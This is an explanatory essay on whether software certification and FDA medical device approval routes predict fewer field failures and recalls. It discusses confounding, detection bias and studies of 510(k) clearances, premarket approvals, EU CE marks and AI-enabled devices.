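# Does Certified Regulatory Compliance Predict Safer Software in Practice?

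## What a software certificate is and how to test whether it predicts safety

Software certification means checking a piece of software, the process that produced it or the organisation behind it against stated requirements, and issuing a formal result if the check succeeds. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft together with the software on board, and airlines rely on that decision when they buy. Private laboratories evaluate firewalls, databases and operating systems against the Common Criteria, an international security standard, because some government agencies require this evaluation. Medical regulators decide which software-driven devices may go on sale. Here, "certificate" covers any such formal result, including a clearance, an approval or a seal, and "assessor" means whoever carries out the check.

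A certificate records only that a check took place and that somebody or something passed it. Buyers and regulators often also expect certified software to fail less often, or do less harm, than uncertified software. This expectation can be tested because there are public, though patchy, records of field failures, which are failures after release such as accidents, discovered vulnerabilities, data breaches, insurance claims and recalls. A recall is the correction or removal of a product already on the market because it breaks the rules or may cause harm, and a software update can count as one.

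### Who checks, and what they check

These checks are collectively called conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the definition in the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000: a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The definition does not mention safety, so an assessment covers safety only to the extent that the specified requirements do.

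The lightest form of assessment is self-declaration, in which the maker checks its own product and declares that it complies. According to Carnahan and Phelps, schemes generally use it where a non-compliant product would do little damage, or where there are penalties and ways to pull bad products from the market. In third-party assessment, an organisation independent of both maker and user checks the product. This may be a laboratory, an auditing firm or, in the European Union, a notified body, which a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Accreditation checks that the assessor is competent. The assessor's independence is limited, however, when the maker chooses it. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, report the criticism that Common Criteria vendors may choose laboratories that are cheaper, faster or less thorough.

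Regulatory approval is the strictest form of certification because a public authority decides whether the product may enter the market. Private assessors may still do much of the evaluation. In aviation, Ferreira and colleagues explain, accredited engineering representatives examine the manufacturer's evidence while the authority oversees them.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory tests a product and compares it with a document listing the security properties its vendor promises. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, mostly covers the development process, including reviews, test coverage and the tracing of each requirement to code. A certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, covers an organisation's policies and procedures, and the auditor need not look closely at any particular program. Many standards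 vary the checking by assurance level, which usually rises with the harm a failure could do.

Software also changes after it is assessed. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 US National Research Council report, notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. In 192 of those, later maintenance had introduced the defect, so no review of the original version could have caught it. Some certification schemes therefore repeat part of the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance.

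### Conforming, correct and safe

Software conforms to a standard when its makers have met the standard's requirements. It is correct when it behaves as its specification describes, and safe when its use does not lead to unacceptable harm. Software can conform to a standard without being correct, and can be correct without being safe.

Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, states the link between conformity and correctness as a theorem that needs proof: "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct". She does not claim that anyone could prove it. She compares certification to verifying a simplified model of a program instead of the program itself. For conformity to imply correctness, the model would have to cover everything the real program can do, assessors would have to be able to check it in practice, and each non-conformity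 they found should correspond to a real error. Actual standards are much looser. Most of their requirements concern activities, such as holding a review or reaching a level of test coverage, whose effect on errors nobody has measured well.

Software that works as designed can still cause deaths. The National Research Council committee describes an American soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates for an air strike into a hand-held GPS receiver. The low-battery light came on, so he changed the battery and then pressed "Fire". The receiver had reset its coordinates to its own location after the battery change, as its designers intended, and three soldiers reportedly died. A check of the code against the design would have found nothing wrong. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose electrical safety certificate rests on a standard that covers the cord but not the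 heating element.

### Four comparisons

The most direct test compares failure counts in certified and uncertified products. The National Research Council committee had one such comparison from Microsoft, where one of its members had taken part in the work. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars to obtain a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had no certificate at first, but during development Microsoft's engineers had modelled likely attacks and run tools that search code for errors without executing it. Critical vulnerabilities were found in Windows Server 2003 at about half the rate of Windows 2000. Some 18 months later, Windows Server 2003 passed an evaluation against the same requirements as Windows 2000. Two products from one company are weak evidence, and the later one benefited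 from whatever Microsoft had learned from the earlier one. Still, both passed the same evaluation even though one had about twice the other's rate of critical vulnerabilities.

Where practically every product is certified, as on airliners, researchers have no uncertified group to study, but they can compare assurance levels. If more checking helps, software at the higher level should contain fewer dangerous defects. The committee cites a 2001 analysis by German and Mooney that found no discernible difference between the anomalies remaining in software certified to Levels A and B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Many of these anomalies were serious and related to safety. Level A's main addition is a demanding form of test coverage, and the committee inferred that this testing did little to expose serious defects. However, Level A software may have been harder to get right, and the extra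 testing may have made it only as good as Level B software.

When a new rule takes effect, researchers can compare failure rates before and after it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway (2015) imagine a field in which several systems have missed their response-time deadlines. The standard's committee adds a requirement on deadlines, and researchers watch whether newer software misses them less often. But programming tools, the products themselves and failure-reporting habits also change over the same years. Tracking a group of products not subject to the rule over the same period helps separate the rule's effect from those other changes. Even then, a requirement can fix the old problem and introduce a new one.

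Researchers can also test a certificate without a second group, by examining whether the defects a check is meant to find are the ones that cause harm. The committee cites a study of fatal accidents in which bugs, meaning code that departs from its specification, accounted for only 3 percent of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. Most of those failures came from earlier mistakes in working out what the software should do. The 3 percent figure may understate how many failures can be prevented by checking code against its specification, because the study includes only accidents that existing checks did not prevent, and good code checking would itself make coding errors rare among them. This method is therefore better for finding what a certificate misses than for measuring what it achieves.

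Security is the opposite, because most reported vulnerabilities are errors in code. Common Criteria evaluations at the usual commercial levels focus on security features such as access control, but an attacker can exploit an error in any component. The committee compared this focus to judging a building's security by its door locks.

### How a good review can look like a bad one

Assurance levels and approval routes depend on risk, so more dangerous products get stricter reviews. A simple count of failures therefore mixes the effect of the review with the danger of the product, a distortion known as confounding by risk.

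| Invented example | Products | Failures under light review | Failures under strict review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk products | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Low-risk products | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | not done |

Suppose a regulator sends all high-risk products to strict review and all low-risk ones to light review, and strict review halves failures among the high-risk products from 200 to 100. The public record shows only those 100 failures and the 40 among lightly reviewed products. An analyst who compares the two rates finds that strictly reviewed products fail 2.5 times as often, and may conclude that strict review is useless or worse. Recall databases don't record the 200 failures that would have occurred without strict review. The nearest substitute is the number of failures in a group of equally risky products that for some reason escaped strict review. In the United States, medical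 devices that went through the FDA's strictest route do have more recalls than others, which we would expect even if the review were effective.

Published studies express such comparisons in several ways. The 2.5 in the example is a risk ratio, one percentage divided by another. An odds ratio compares the odds of failing, 100 to 900 against 40 to 960, and comes to about 2.7. It is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare but differs more as they become common, so an odds ratio of 2.7 does not mean "2.7 times as likely". A hazard ratio compares failure rates over time among products that have not yet failed, so it suits studies where some products have been on sale for ten years and others for one. It would be about 2.6 here if both invented groups failed at steady rates over the same period. A value of 1 means no difference for all three measures.

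A 95 percent confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. For the risk ratio of 2.5, the interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. With a tenth as many products, and 10 failures against 4, it would run from about 0.8 to 7.7, which is consistent with no difference. More data would narrow the interval around 2.5 but bring the estimate no closer to the review's true effect, because the interval does not account for bias.

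Detection bias arises when some products' failures are more likely to be detected than others'. The committee quotes a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed more than 1,000 medical device failures and found that only 1 percent had been reported to the FDA. When so few failures are reported, a modest difference in how diligently makers report them can outweigh a real difference in safety. If makers of strictly reviewed devices reported 3 percent of their failures and other makers reported 1 percent, the strictly reviewed devices would appear three times as dangerous even if all the devices were equally safe.

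Failure counts can also mislead when one program is used more than another. Suppose, in another invented example, that a certified program has 10 known failures in 100,000 installations and an uncertified one has 4 in 10,000. The certified program has more failures but only a quarter of the failure rate. Researchers therefore need to divide failures by installations, hours of use or flights, but vendors often keep those numbers private.

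Organisations that seek a certificate tend to differ beforehand from those that do not, which is called selection. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied an example from outside software, the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001, which prescribes procedures but sets no injury rate. For the working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The certifier Bureau Veritas summarises one result as certified systems attracting safer organisations. Another certifier, BSI, highlights a 20 percent fall in injury and illness rates among adopters. Both companies sell this kind of certificate, so their summaries deserve caution, but the two results are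 distinct and can both be true.

Either would make the certificate a useful predictor. A buyer choosing a supplier may not care whether the certificate made the firm careful or careful firms sought the certificate. The difference should matter to a regulator thinking of making it compulsory, because once every firm must have the certificate, it no longer distinguishes careful firms from careless ones, and the only remaining benefit is any improvement that certification itself causes. The invented example shows the reverse, a review that reduces failures yet predicts more of them.

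### The evidence in 2007

The National Research Council committee studied how to make software dependable and how anyone could know that it was. It found a "pervasive lack of evidence" on how often software fails, which development methods work and what benefits certification schemes bring. It judged that existing schemes had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. It was most critical of security certification, which it called a "dismal failure". Avionics had had remarkably few serious software failures, but the committee doubted that the detailed procedures were the reason and thought a culture of caution and close attention to detail probably explained much of the record. It called claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible" when they rested only on having followed a prescribed process.

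The committee proposed putting the burden of proof on the developer, who should state explicitly what the software will do and under which conditions, and support the claim with evidence that an outsider can examine. Certification should then consist of inspecting that argument. The committee also asked for systematic data on software failures. Because such data were scarce, its own verdict on certification rested on a handful of comparisons, expert testimony and considerable professional judgment.

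### The unplanned experiment

Graydon and Holloway took up the question at a workshop they organised in May 2014. They argue that anyone who accepts a risk because software conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard works, is running an experiment in which developers build the software and find out later whether it was safe. If nobody collects suitable data, the experiment is unplanned and will probably never produce an answer.

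Graydon and Holloway argue that aviation's strong safety record over decades of using software standards does not show that the standards made flying safer. Conformity and safety may both result from something else, such as the care developers take, and nobody has measured the correlation between them. Measuring it is hard because accidents are so rare, editions of the standards overlap, and assessors differ in strictness. A standard that worked for older aircraft may also work less well for more complex and autonomous ones.

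Before testing whether a standard "works", one has to decide what the word means, and they found no agreed definition. They distinguish four:

- The standard reduces and bounds uncertainty about a claim, for example that the software will not contribute to an accident. This is closest to what people who rely on certificates assume.
- Developers who use it make fewer mistakes of particular kinds, or catch more of them, usually kinds familiar from past accidents.
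- It promotes competence, by teaching good practice or by keeping incompetent firms out of the market.
- It gives certifiers leverage, so that a capable assessor can refuse an unsafe system or insist on a better design, even if the text of the standard is mediocre.

How a standard works affects how one reads the evidence. If it works by keeping incompetent firms out, the difference between certified and uncertified firms is partly the standard's effect, and a researcher who adjusts it away as selection will miss the benefit. If it works by giving assessors leverage over firms, the same standard may succeed under one assessor and fail under another.

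Graydon and Holloway also distinguish between the standard as written, the standard as applied, and the "recipe", the particular combination of techniques that a developer uses to comply. Researchers can test individual techniques by experiment, which gives firmer evidence of cause than accident records do, but few have done so. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, noted that little empirical evidence supported the intuition that coding rules prevent faults, despite the rules' wide use. A technique that works alone may also not work in combination with others.

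For the most critical software there may be no failures to count. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a paper for the same workshop, proposed treating certification as grounds for a probability instead. Let p be the probability that the software has no fault of the relevant kind, and q the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have such a fault. The probability of surviving n independent uses without failure is then

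p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero while p stays the same. An assessor with good reason to put p above 0.99 could therefore be at least 99% confident that no such failure will occur over the life of a fleet. Stricter checking raises p, and a record of failure-free flights gives some confidence in the second part in case a fault does exist. The difficulty is estimating p. They suggested asking certifiers for estimates and counting the systems that have never shown a failure of the relevant kind, but admitted that both methods have weaknesses.

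McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, also considered it infeasible to correlate standards with accidents. He proposed testing whether higher assurance levels at least remove more doubt than lower ones, first through expert review and then through experiments and company data. He suspected that some standards would fail this test, possibly including the European one for railway software.

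Graydon and Holloway wanted standards committees to define what "works" means for their standards, companies to release failure data through a trusted intermediary that would remove names, and employers to lend professional developers as experimental subjects. No published study appears to have carried out that programme for a safety-critical software standard, though later work covers parts of it. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) covers only one part of what a standard may require. Ferreira and colleagues compared the Common Criteria with DO-178C by interviewing 18 experts, which gives evidence of how practitioners see certification but no failure counts. The closest thing to the outcome data Graydon and Holloway wanted is for security products. *sec-certs* (2023) introduced an automatic method for linking Common Criteria certificates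 to the US government's public database of known vulnerabilities.

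## FDA medical device approvals and the recalls that followed

The FDA publishes its decisions to allow medical devices on the market and the recalls that follow, and researchers can match the two by submission number. It also has a light review and a strict one, so researchers can compare devices that went through each. Most device recalls have nothing to do with software, so the results mainly concern regulatory review in general.

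### Clearance and premarket approval

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (low risk, such as tongue depressors), Class II (moderate risk, such as powered wheelchairs) and Class III (high risk, such as implantable pacemakers). About two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most Class I devices, are exempt from formal evaluation, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012).

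Class II devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer chooses one or more predicates, which are legally marketed devices with a similar intended use, and submits evidence that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to them. The evidence is often laboratory testing and a description of the design, without a clinical trial. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale, and later devices can use it as a predicate. A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device must file a new 510(k). Kramer and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) count in which the FDA cleared 90 percent of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices between 2003 and 2007.

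Clearance is therefore a relative judgement. The submission demonstrates that a device is "as safe and effective" as one already on sale, in the FDA's words (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*). If the earlier device has a dangerous flaw, the new one may well share it. The comparisons also form chains, along which small differences can add up to a large one. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced 97 percent of the surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 to six devices from before 1976. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine judged substantial equivalence inadequate as a guarantee of safety and called for its replacement.

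Class III devices normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer cannot rely on an earlier product and must run a clinical trial to provide reasonable assurance that its own device is safe and effective. These trials are often weaker than drug trials. Kramer and colleagues describe a review of 123 studies behind 78 cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2007. Only 27 percent of the studies randomized patients, and the average study had 308 patients. After approval, the manufacturer can change the device by filing supplements, which the FDA treats as modifications of the original rather than new devices.

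### Two ways of counting

The FDA also grades recalls, but in the opposite order from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious and means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined the 113 Class I recalls from 2005 through 2009. Eighty of the devices (71 percent) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 percent) had premarket approval and 8 (7 percent) were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the regulatory process needed reform, but they did not divide the recalls by the number of devices in each group, so their percentages are not failure rates.

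In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared recalls with the total number of devices. They followed all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or originally approved from 2008 through 2017 until the end of 2019. Their statistical model adjusted for medical specialty and for time on the market, which ranged from 2 to 12 years. It used the time to each device's first recall, so that a few devices with many recalls could not dominate the result. The researchers expected cleared devices to have a higher risk of recall than approved devices, but found that approved devices had the higher risk.

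| Dubin and colleagues | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices recalled | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within 9 years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within 9 years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices with 510(k) clearance (95 percent confidence interval, 2.2 to 3.4). For Class I recalls, the hazard ratio was 7.3 (4.4 to 12.1). Yet 97 percent of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance.

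Both figures are correct because cleared devices outnumber approved ones by about 91 to 1. For every 1,000 devices in the study, manufacturers recalled about 105 of the 989 cleared devices and 3 of the 11 approved ones. Cleared devices therefore made up 97 percent of recalls, but would have made up 99 percent if both groups had been recalled at the same rate. The 97 percent figure matters for hospitals and for the FDA's workload, but it is not evidence that clearance lets through more bad devices than approval would.

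The same reasoning applies to the 2011 percentages. Devices with premarket approval make up only about 1 percent of newly marketed devices but accounted for 19 percent of the most serious recalls. Exempt devices make up two-thirds of new products and accounted for only 7 percent. By this rough measure, groups of devices that received less review had fewer serious recalls relative to their share of new products, as we would expect if the FDA saves its review for dangerous products.

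### Why approved devices have more recalls

This is the confounding by risk described in the previous section. One way to check for it is to compare devices of different risk that took the same route. Some Class III devices used to go through 510(k) clearance. In the GAO count, they were about 2 percent of all clearances between 2003 and 2007, but Kramer and colleagues note that they made up 13 of the 80 cleared devices, or 16 percent, in the 2011 study of serious recalls. The periods do not match exactly, but that does not easily explain such a large gap. Even among devices that had the same lighter review, the high-risk ones had far more than their share of serious recalls.

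A fair test of premarket approval would compare devices that went through this stricter route with similar devices that did not. Neither the 2011 nor the 2021 study made this comparison. Dubin and colleagues adjusted for specialty, but that helps only a little because devices as different as a pacemaker and a blood-pressure cuff are both cardiovascular. Of the 16 approved devices with Class I recalls, 11 were cardiovascular.

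Closer monitoring probably adds to the gap. Dubin and colleagues note that approved devices are more often subject to further studies and surveillance after they reach the market, so their faults are more likely to be found.

The result also depends on what counts as a device. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals. If a supplement introduced a fault, the FDA listed the recall under the original device, as it did with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart. Earlier research found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, depending on the type. But a significantly changed 510(k) device gets a new clearance, so it counts as a separate device. Suppose each of the 310 approved devices had ten supplements and an analyst counted every version. The recall rate would then be 84 out of 3,410, or 2.5 percent, well below the 10.7 percent for cleared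 devices.

This probably explains much of the disagreement in the literature. Dubin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a higher risk for cleared devices, by factors of 2 and 11.5. The study that found a factor of 2 counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 in ten, so it probably included supplements. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* also found that studies comparing the two routes contradicted each other. Supplements may themselves add some risk. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* linked each additional supplement per year to a 28 percent higher risk of recall.

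None of this shows that premarket approval works, because the 2.7 figure could arise whether the review prevents many failures among dangerous devices or none. Comparing approved devices with each other provides some evidence, because the quality of their trials varies. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, followed 193 devices that the FDA approved from 2014 through 2023. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that 35.2 percent had serious recalls and 10.4 percent had Class I recalls.

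Devices with stronger trials were less likely to have Class I recalls, the most serious kind. These recalls affected 33.3 percent of devices whose main study had no control group, 12.4 percent of those compared with earlier patients, and 6.3 percent of those compared with a control group treated at the same time. This pattern rests on 20 devices with Class I recalls, and controlled trials may be easier to run for less dangerous devices. Most other features of the device, its main trial and its review did not predict serious recalls. However, 40.0 percent of devices for which the FDA had required further studies after approval had serious recalls, compared with 22.6 percent of other devices. The FDA may have correctly identified the doubtful devices, or the extra studies may have found more faults.

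The main studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Mooghali and colleagues attributed 71.7 percent of recalls to causes already present before approval, such as faulty design, so longer or larger trials might have caught some of them.

### Predicates with recalls of their own

All devices cleared through the 510(k) route receive the same certificate, but their chances of recall differ considerably. Dhawan and colleagues matched all 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 through 2023 to the recall database and found that 5,355 of them, or 11.1 percent, had at least one recall. The median device had been on the market for 9.6 years. Among plastic surgery devices, the recall rate ranged from 4.1 percent for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6 percent for implants and fixation devices, though the second group had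 only 41 devices.

The submission itself can predict some of the variation. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (*JAMA*, 2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 through 2018. The researchers used a text-extraction program to find the predicates, or earlier devices, that each submission cited, then checked whether the new device had a Class I or II recall by the end of 2020. Overall, 11.4 percent did. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have such a recall than devices whose predicates had none, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

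Two other features mattered less. Submissions that cited more predicates had slightly more recalls, by about 1.3 points for each standard deviation increase in the number cited. Submissions whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer, by about 0.8 points. This may be because faults in older predicates have had more time to appear, although the study could not test this.

Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls is a strong warning sign, but only 0.8 percent of submissions, or about 280 devices, did so. The extra 9.3 percentage points in their recall rate amount to roughly 26 of the 4,007 recalls in the sample. If the FDA had refused all of these submissions, the overall recall rate would hardly have changed.

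A companion study in the same issue, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), looked only at Class I recalls, the most serious kind. US rules allow a manufacturer to use a device with a Class I recall as a predicate. Compared with matched controls, devices cleared on the basis of such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (interval 3.6 to 11.4). The researchers also looked at 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44 percent) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. Becker's Hospital Review wrongly presented this as more than two in five of all devices the FDA authorised by this route. In the larger study, 94 percent of submissions cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

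A new device may inherit a design fault from its predicate, or it may belong to a type of product, such as infusion pumps, that would be recalled often whichever predicates manufacturers cited. In the second case, forbidding recalled predicates would lead manufacturers to cite others without making the devices safer. In either case, the predicates' recall history is useful to a hospital choosing between two cleared devices, and it cannot be learned from the clearance alone.

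### Devices launched first in Europe

Another comparison uses the difference between US and EU regulation. Under EU rules that have since been replaced, a manufacturer chose one of 74 notified bodies to assess its device. The device could receive a CE mark, which allowed its sale throughout the EU, if there was evidence that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This evidence could be much more limited than that required for US premarket approval. Manufacturers often launched new high-risk devices in Europe years before launching them in the United States.

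Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, examined 309 novel cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27 percent) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After adjusting for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, they found a hazard ratio of 2.9 for devices approved first in the EU. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because the smaller group had only 11 events.

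Of the 232 devices, 103 had approval only in the EU, and the FDA may have turned some of these down. Kramer and colleagues describe a small study of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five of which already had EU approval. The adjusted model included a separate term for EU-only devices, which should limit their effect on the hazard ratio but does not remove differences between devices that companies chose to launch in different places. Hwang and colleagues suggested in a press release carried by Medical Xpress, *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), that devices introduced earlier in their development were more likely to cause harm. The hazard ratio of 2.9 thus combines the effects of a lighter review and a less mature product. The lighter review may have made the early launch possible, but the study cannot show how much of the difference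 a stricter European review would have removed.

An earlier study, *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011), found no gap between Europe and the US in the rate of the most serious recalls. Davis and colleagues worked for the Boston Consulting Group, and Kramer and colleagues report that AdvaMed, a US trade association of device makers, funded the work, which was not peer reviewed. Davis and colleagues matched 849 of the 1,412 safety reports that national authorities filed between 2005 and 2009 to published notices. They excluded diagnostics and radiology, graded the rest by the FDA's definitions, removed notices that were not recalls and, where they could, corrected their grades against the FDA's own. This left 63 recalls equivalent to Class I. They multiplied by 1.66 to allow for the unmatched reports, which gave 105, or 21 a year. Two US studies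 had found between 21 and 22 a year, so Davis and colleagues concluded that earlier approval in Europe did not appear to reduce safety.

The study's industry funding is a reason for caution, but a more serious problem is that it compares numbers of recalls, not recall rates. Davis and colleagues state that a comparison of rates "is not feasible", because nobody could determine how many devices were on the European market. Equal numbers of recalls are weak evidence of equal rates. Kramer and colleagues note that the EU had approved more devices, so the same number of recalls could even mean a lower rate in Europe. That inference holds only if European authorities recorded serious problems as thoroughly as the FDA did. Five countries accounted for 85 percent of the European reports, which suggests that many others recorded little.

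The two studies also measured different things, so their results can both be right. The consultants counted serious recalls of nearly all devices, many of which were sold in both Europe and the United States. They matched 23 Class I recalls to entries in the FDA's database, so many of the same recalls were in both totals. Approval times for 510(k) devices differed by only a few months. Europe's long lead was mainly for devices that needed premarket approval, which were about 1 percent of new products, so a higher risk among them would barely change the total. Hwang and colleagues studied novel devices, where the two systems differed most, and had a denominator for calculating rates. Their study is the better evidence on whether the place of first approval predicts later problems, though not on why.

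### Software's share of recalls

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices. Software, usually its design, was the recorded cause of 3,715 of them (9 percent). This group excluded devices with machine learning, which had only 162 recalls. A broader search for recalls that mentioned software in the product's name, description or reason for recall found 9,639 (22 percent), but many of these had other causes, such as a faulty component in a machine that also ran software.

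The FDA checks the recorded causes, but manufacturers supply most of the analysis. About a quarter of the 43,100 recalls had a cause recorded as "other", unknown or under investigation, so the 9 percent figure may be too low. In the study of supplements, software design accounted for 21 of the 193 recalls of devices with premarket approval (10.9 percent), but only 2 of the 43 Class I recalls.

The most recent figures come from Sedgwick, a company that manages insurance claims and recalls. According to the trade magazine 24x7, software caused 24 of the 219 device recalls in the first quarter of 2026 (11 percent), behind device failure with 41. In the second quarter of 2025, 24x7 reported software as the leading cause, with 44 of 251 recalls (nearly 18 percent). Because the share can change this much, a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

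Older figures use other definitions. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* cites a study in which 1,210 of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 involved computers, and software bugs caused 64 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all recalls. The FDA's own count attributed just under 8 percent of recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software. These figures suggest that software usually causes at most about a sixth of device recalls, so the overall recall rate is a weak measure of how well the FDA reviews software. None of the studies of approval routes or predicates reports software failures separately.

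### What recalls miss

A recall usually depends on the manufacturer noticing a problem and acting on it. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of cases and began every recall voluntarily. The FDA has not ordered a recall since 1992. In one case GAO describes, a maker of warming blankets for hypothermia patients failed to report burns to the FDA as the law requires. An FDA inspector discovered the problem in 2023, and the recall began in December 2024. A careless company may therefore have fewer recalls than a careful one, at least for a while.

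Some harmful devices are never recalled. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that Bayer withdrew from the market without a formal recall. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4,994 reports of problems with it from only ten months of 2018. Laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body, can spread undetected cancer and led to FDA warnings but no recall. Both devices would count as successes in a study of recalls.

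Recall classes describe the danger to a person exposed to the device, not how many people were hurt. Dubin and colleagues judge that the DePuy ASR metal hip implant, which had a Class II recall, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that had a Class I recall.

Each recall also counts once, whatever its size. Dhawan and colleagues list a Class II recall of two laser consoles whose labels lacked a required "DANGER" symbol. They also list a Class I recall of breast tissue expanders linked to a rare cancer, for which the manufacturer reported more than four million units. In the first half of 2026, device recalls in the United States fell by 5 percent from a year earlier, while the number of recalled units rose about sixfold to 313 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Product Units in Recalls Surge 346% in the H1 2025* (2026). Two recalls of medical kits over sterility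 accounted for 172 million of those units.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions would be closer to actual harm than recalls are, and the FDA receives two to four million a year. But manufacturers and hospitals do not report everything, many doctors think reporting is futile, and a report does not establish that the device caused the injury. Devices that are used more also tend to generate more reports, and the FDA's database does not show how many patients used each device. Dubin and colleagues and Mooghali and colleagues both point to unique device identifiers, which the FDA now tracks in a database. If hospitals recorded these identifiers in patients' health records, researchers could calculate injuries per patient for each device and compare approval routes.

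## AI-enabled medical devices and the attempt to certify their developers

Most of the recalls in the previous section had nothing to do with software. AI-enabled devices allow a closer look at software, because a program, usually one trained on data, does part of the medical work. It may flag a suspicious area on an X-ray, remove noise from an MRI scan or detect an irregular heartbeat. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and several research teams have matched that list to the recall database. The agency has also experimented with certifying the companies that write the software.

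### The devices and the evidence behind them

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices between September 1995 and June 2026. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total were in radiology. Most of the authorisations (1,553, or 96.2 percent) were 510(k) clearances, which rest on similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate. Only 21 were premarket approvals. The other 40 were De Novo classifications, a route for new devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate but can then serve as predicates for later devices. Twenty-two of the 40 opened product categories in which the FDA later granted 181 clearances.

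Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a product with three separately cleared versions appears three times. When Alshahrani merged such versions, 1,195 devices remained. A quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI functions. The list therefore mixes small programs with large machines that can fail in many ways unrelated to AI.

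Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from products without any AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a device can be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one whose AI did a different job.

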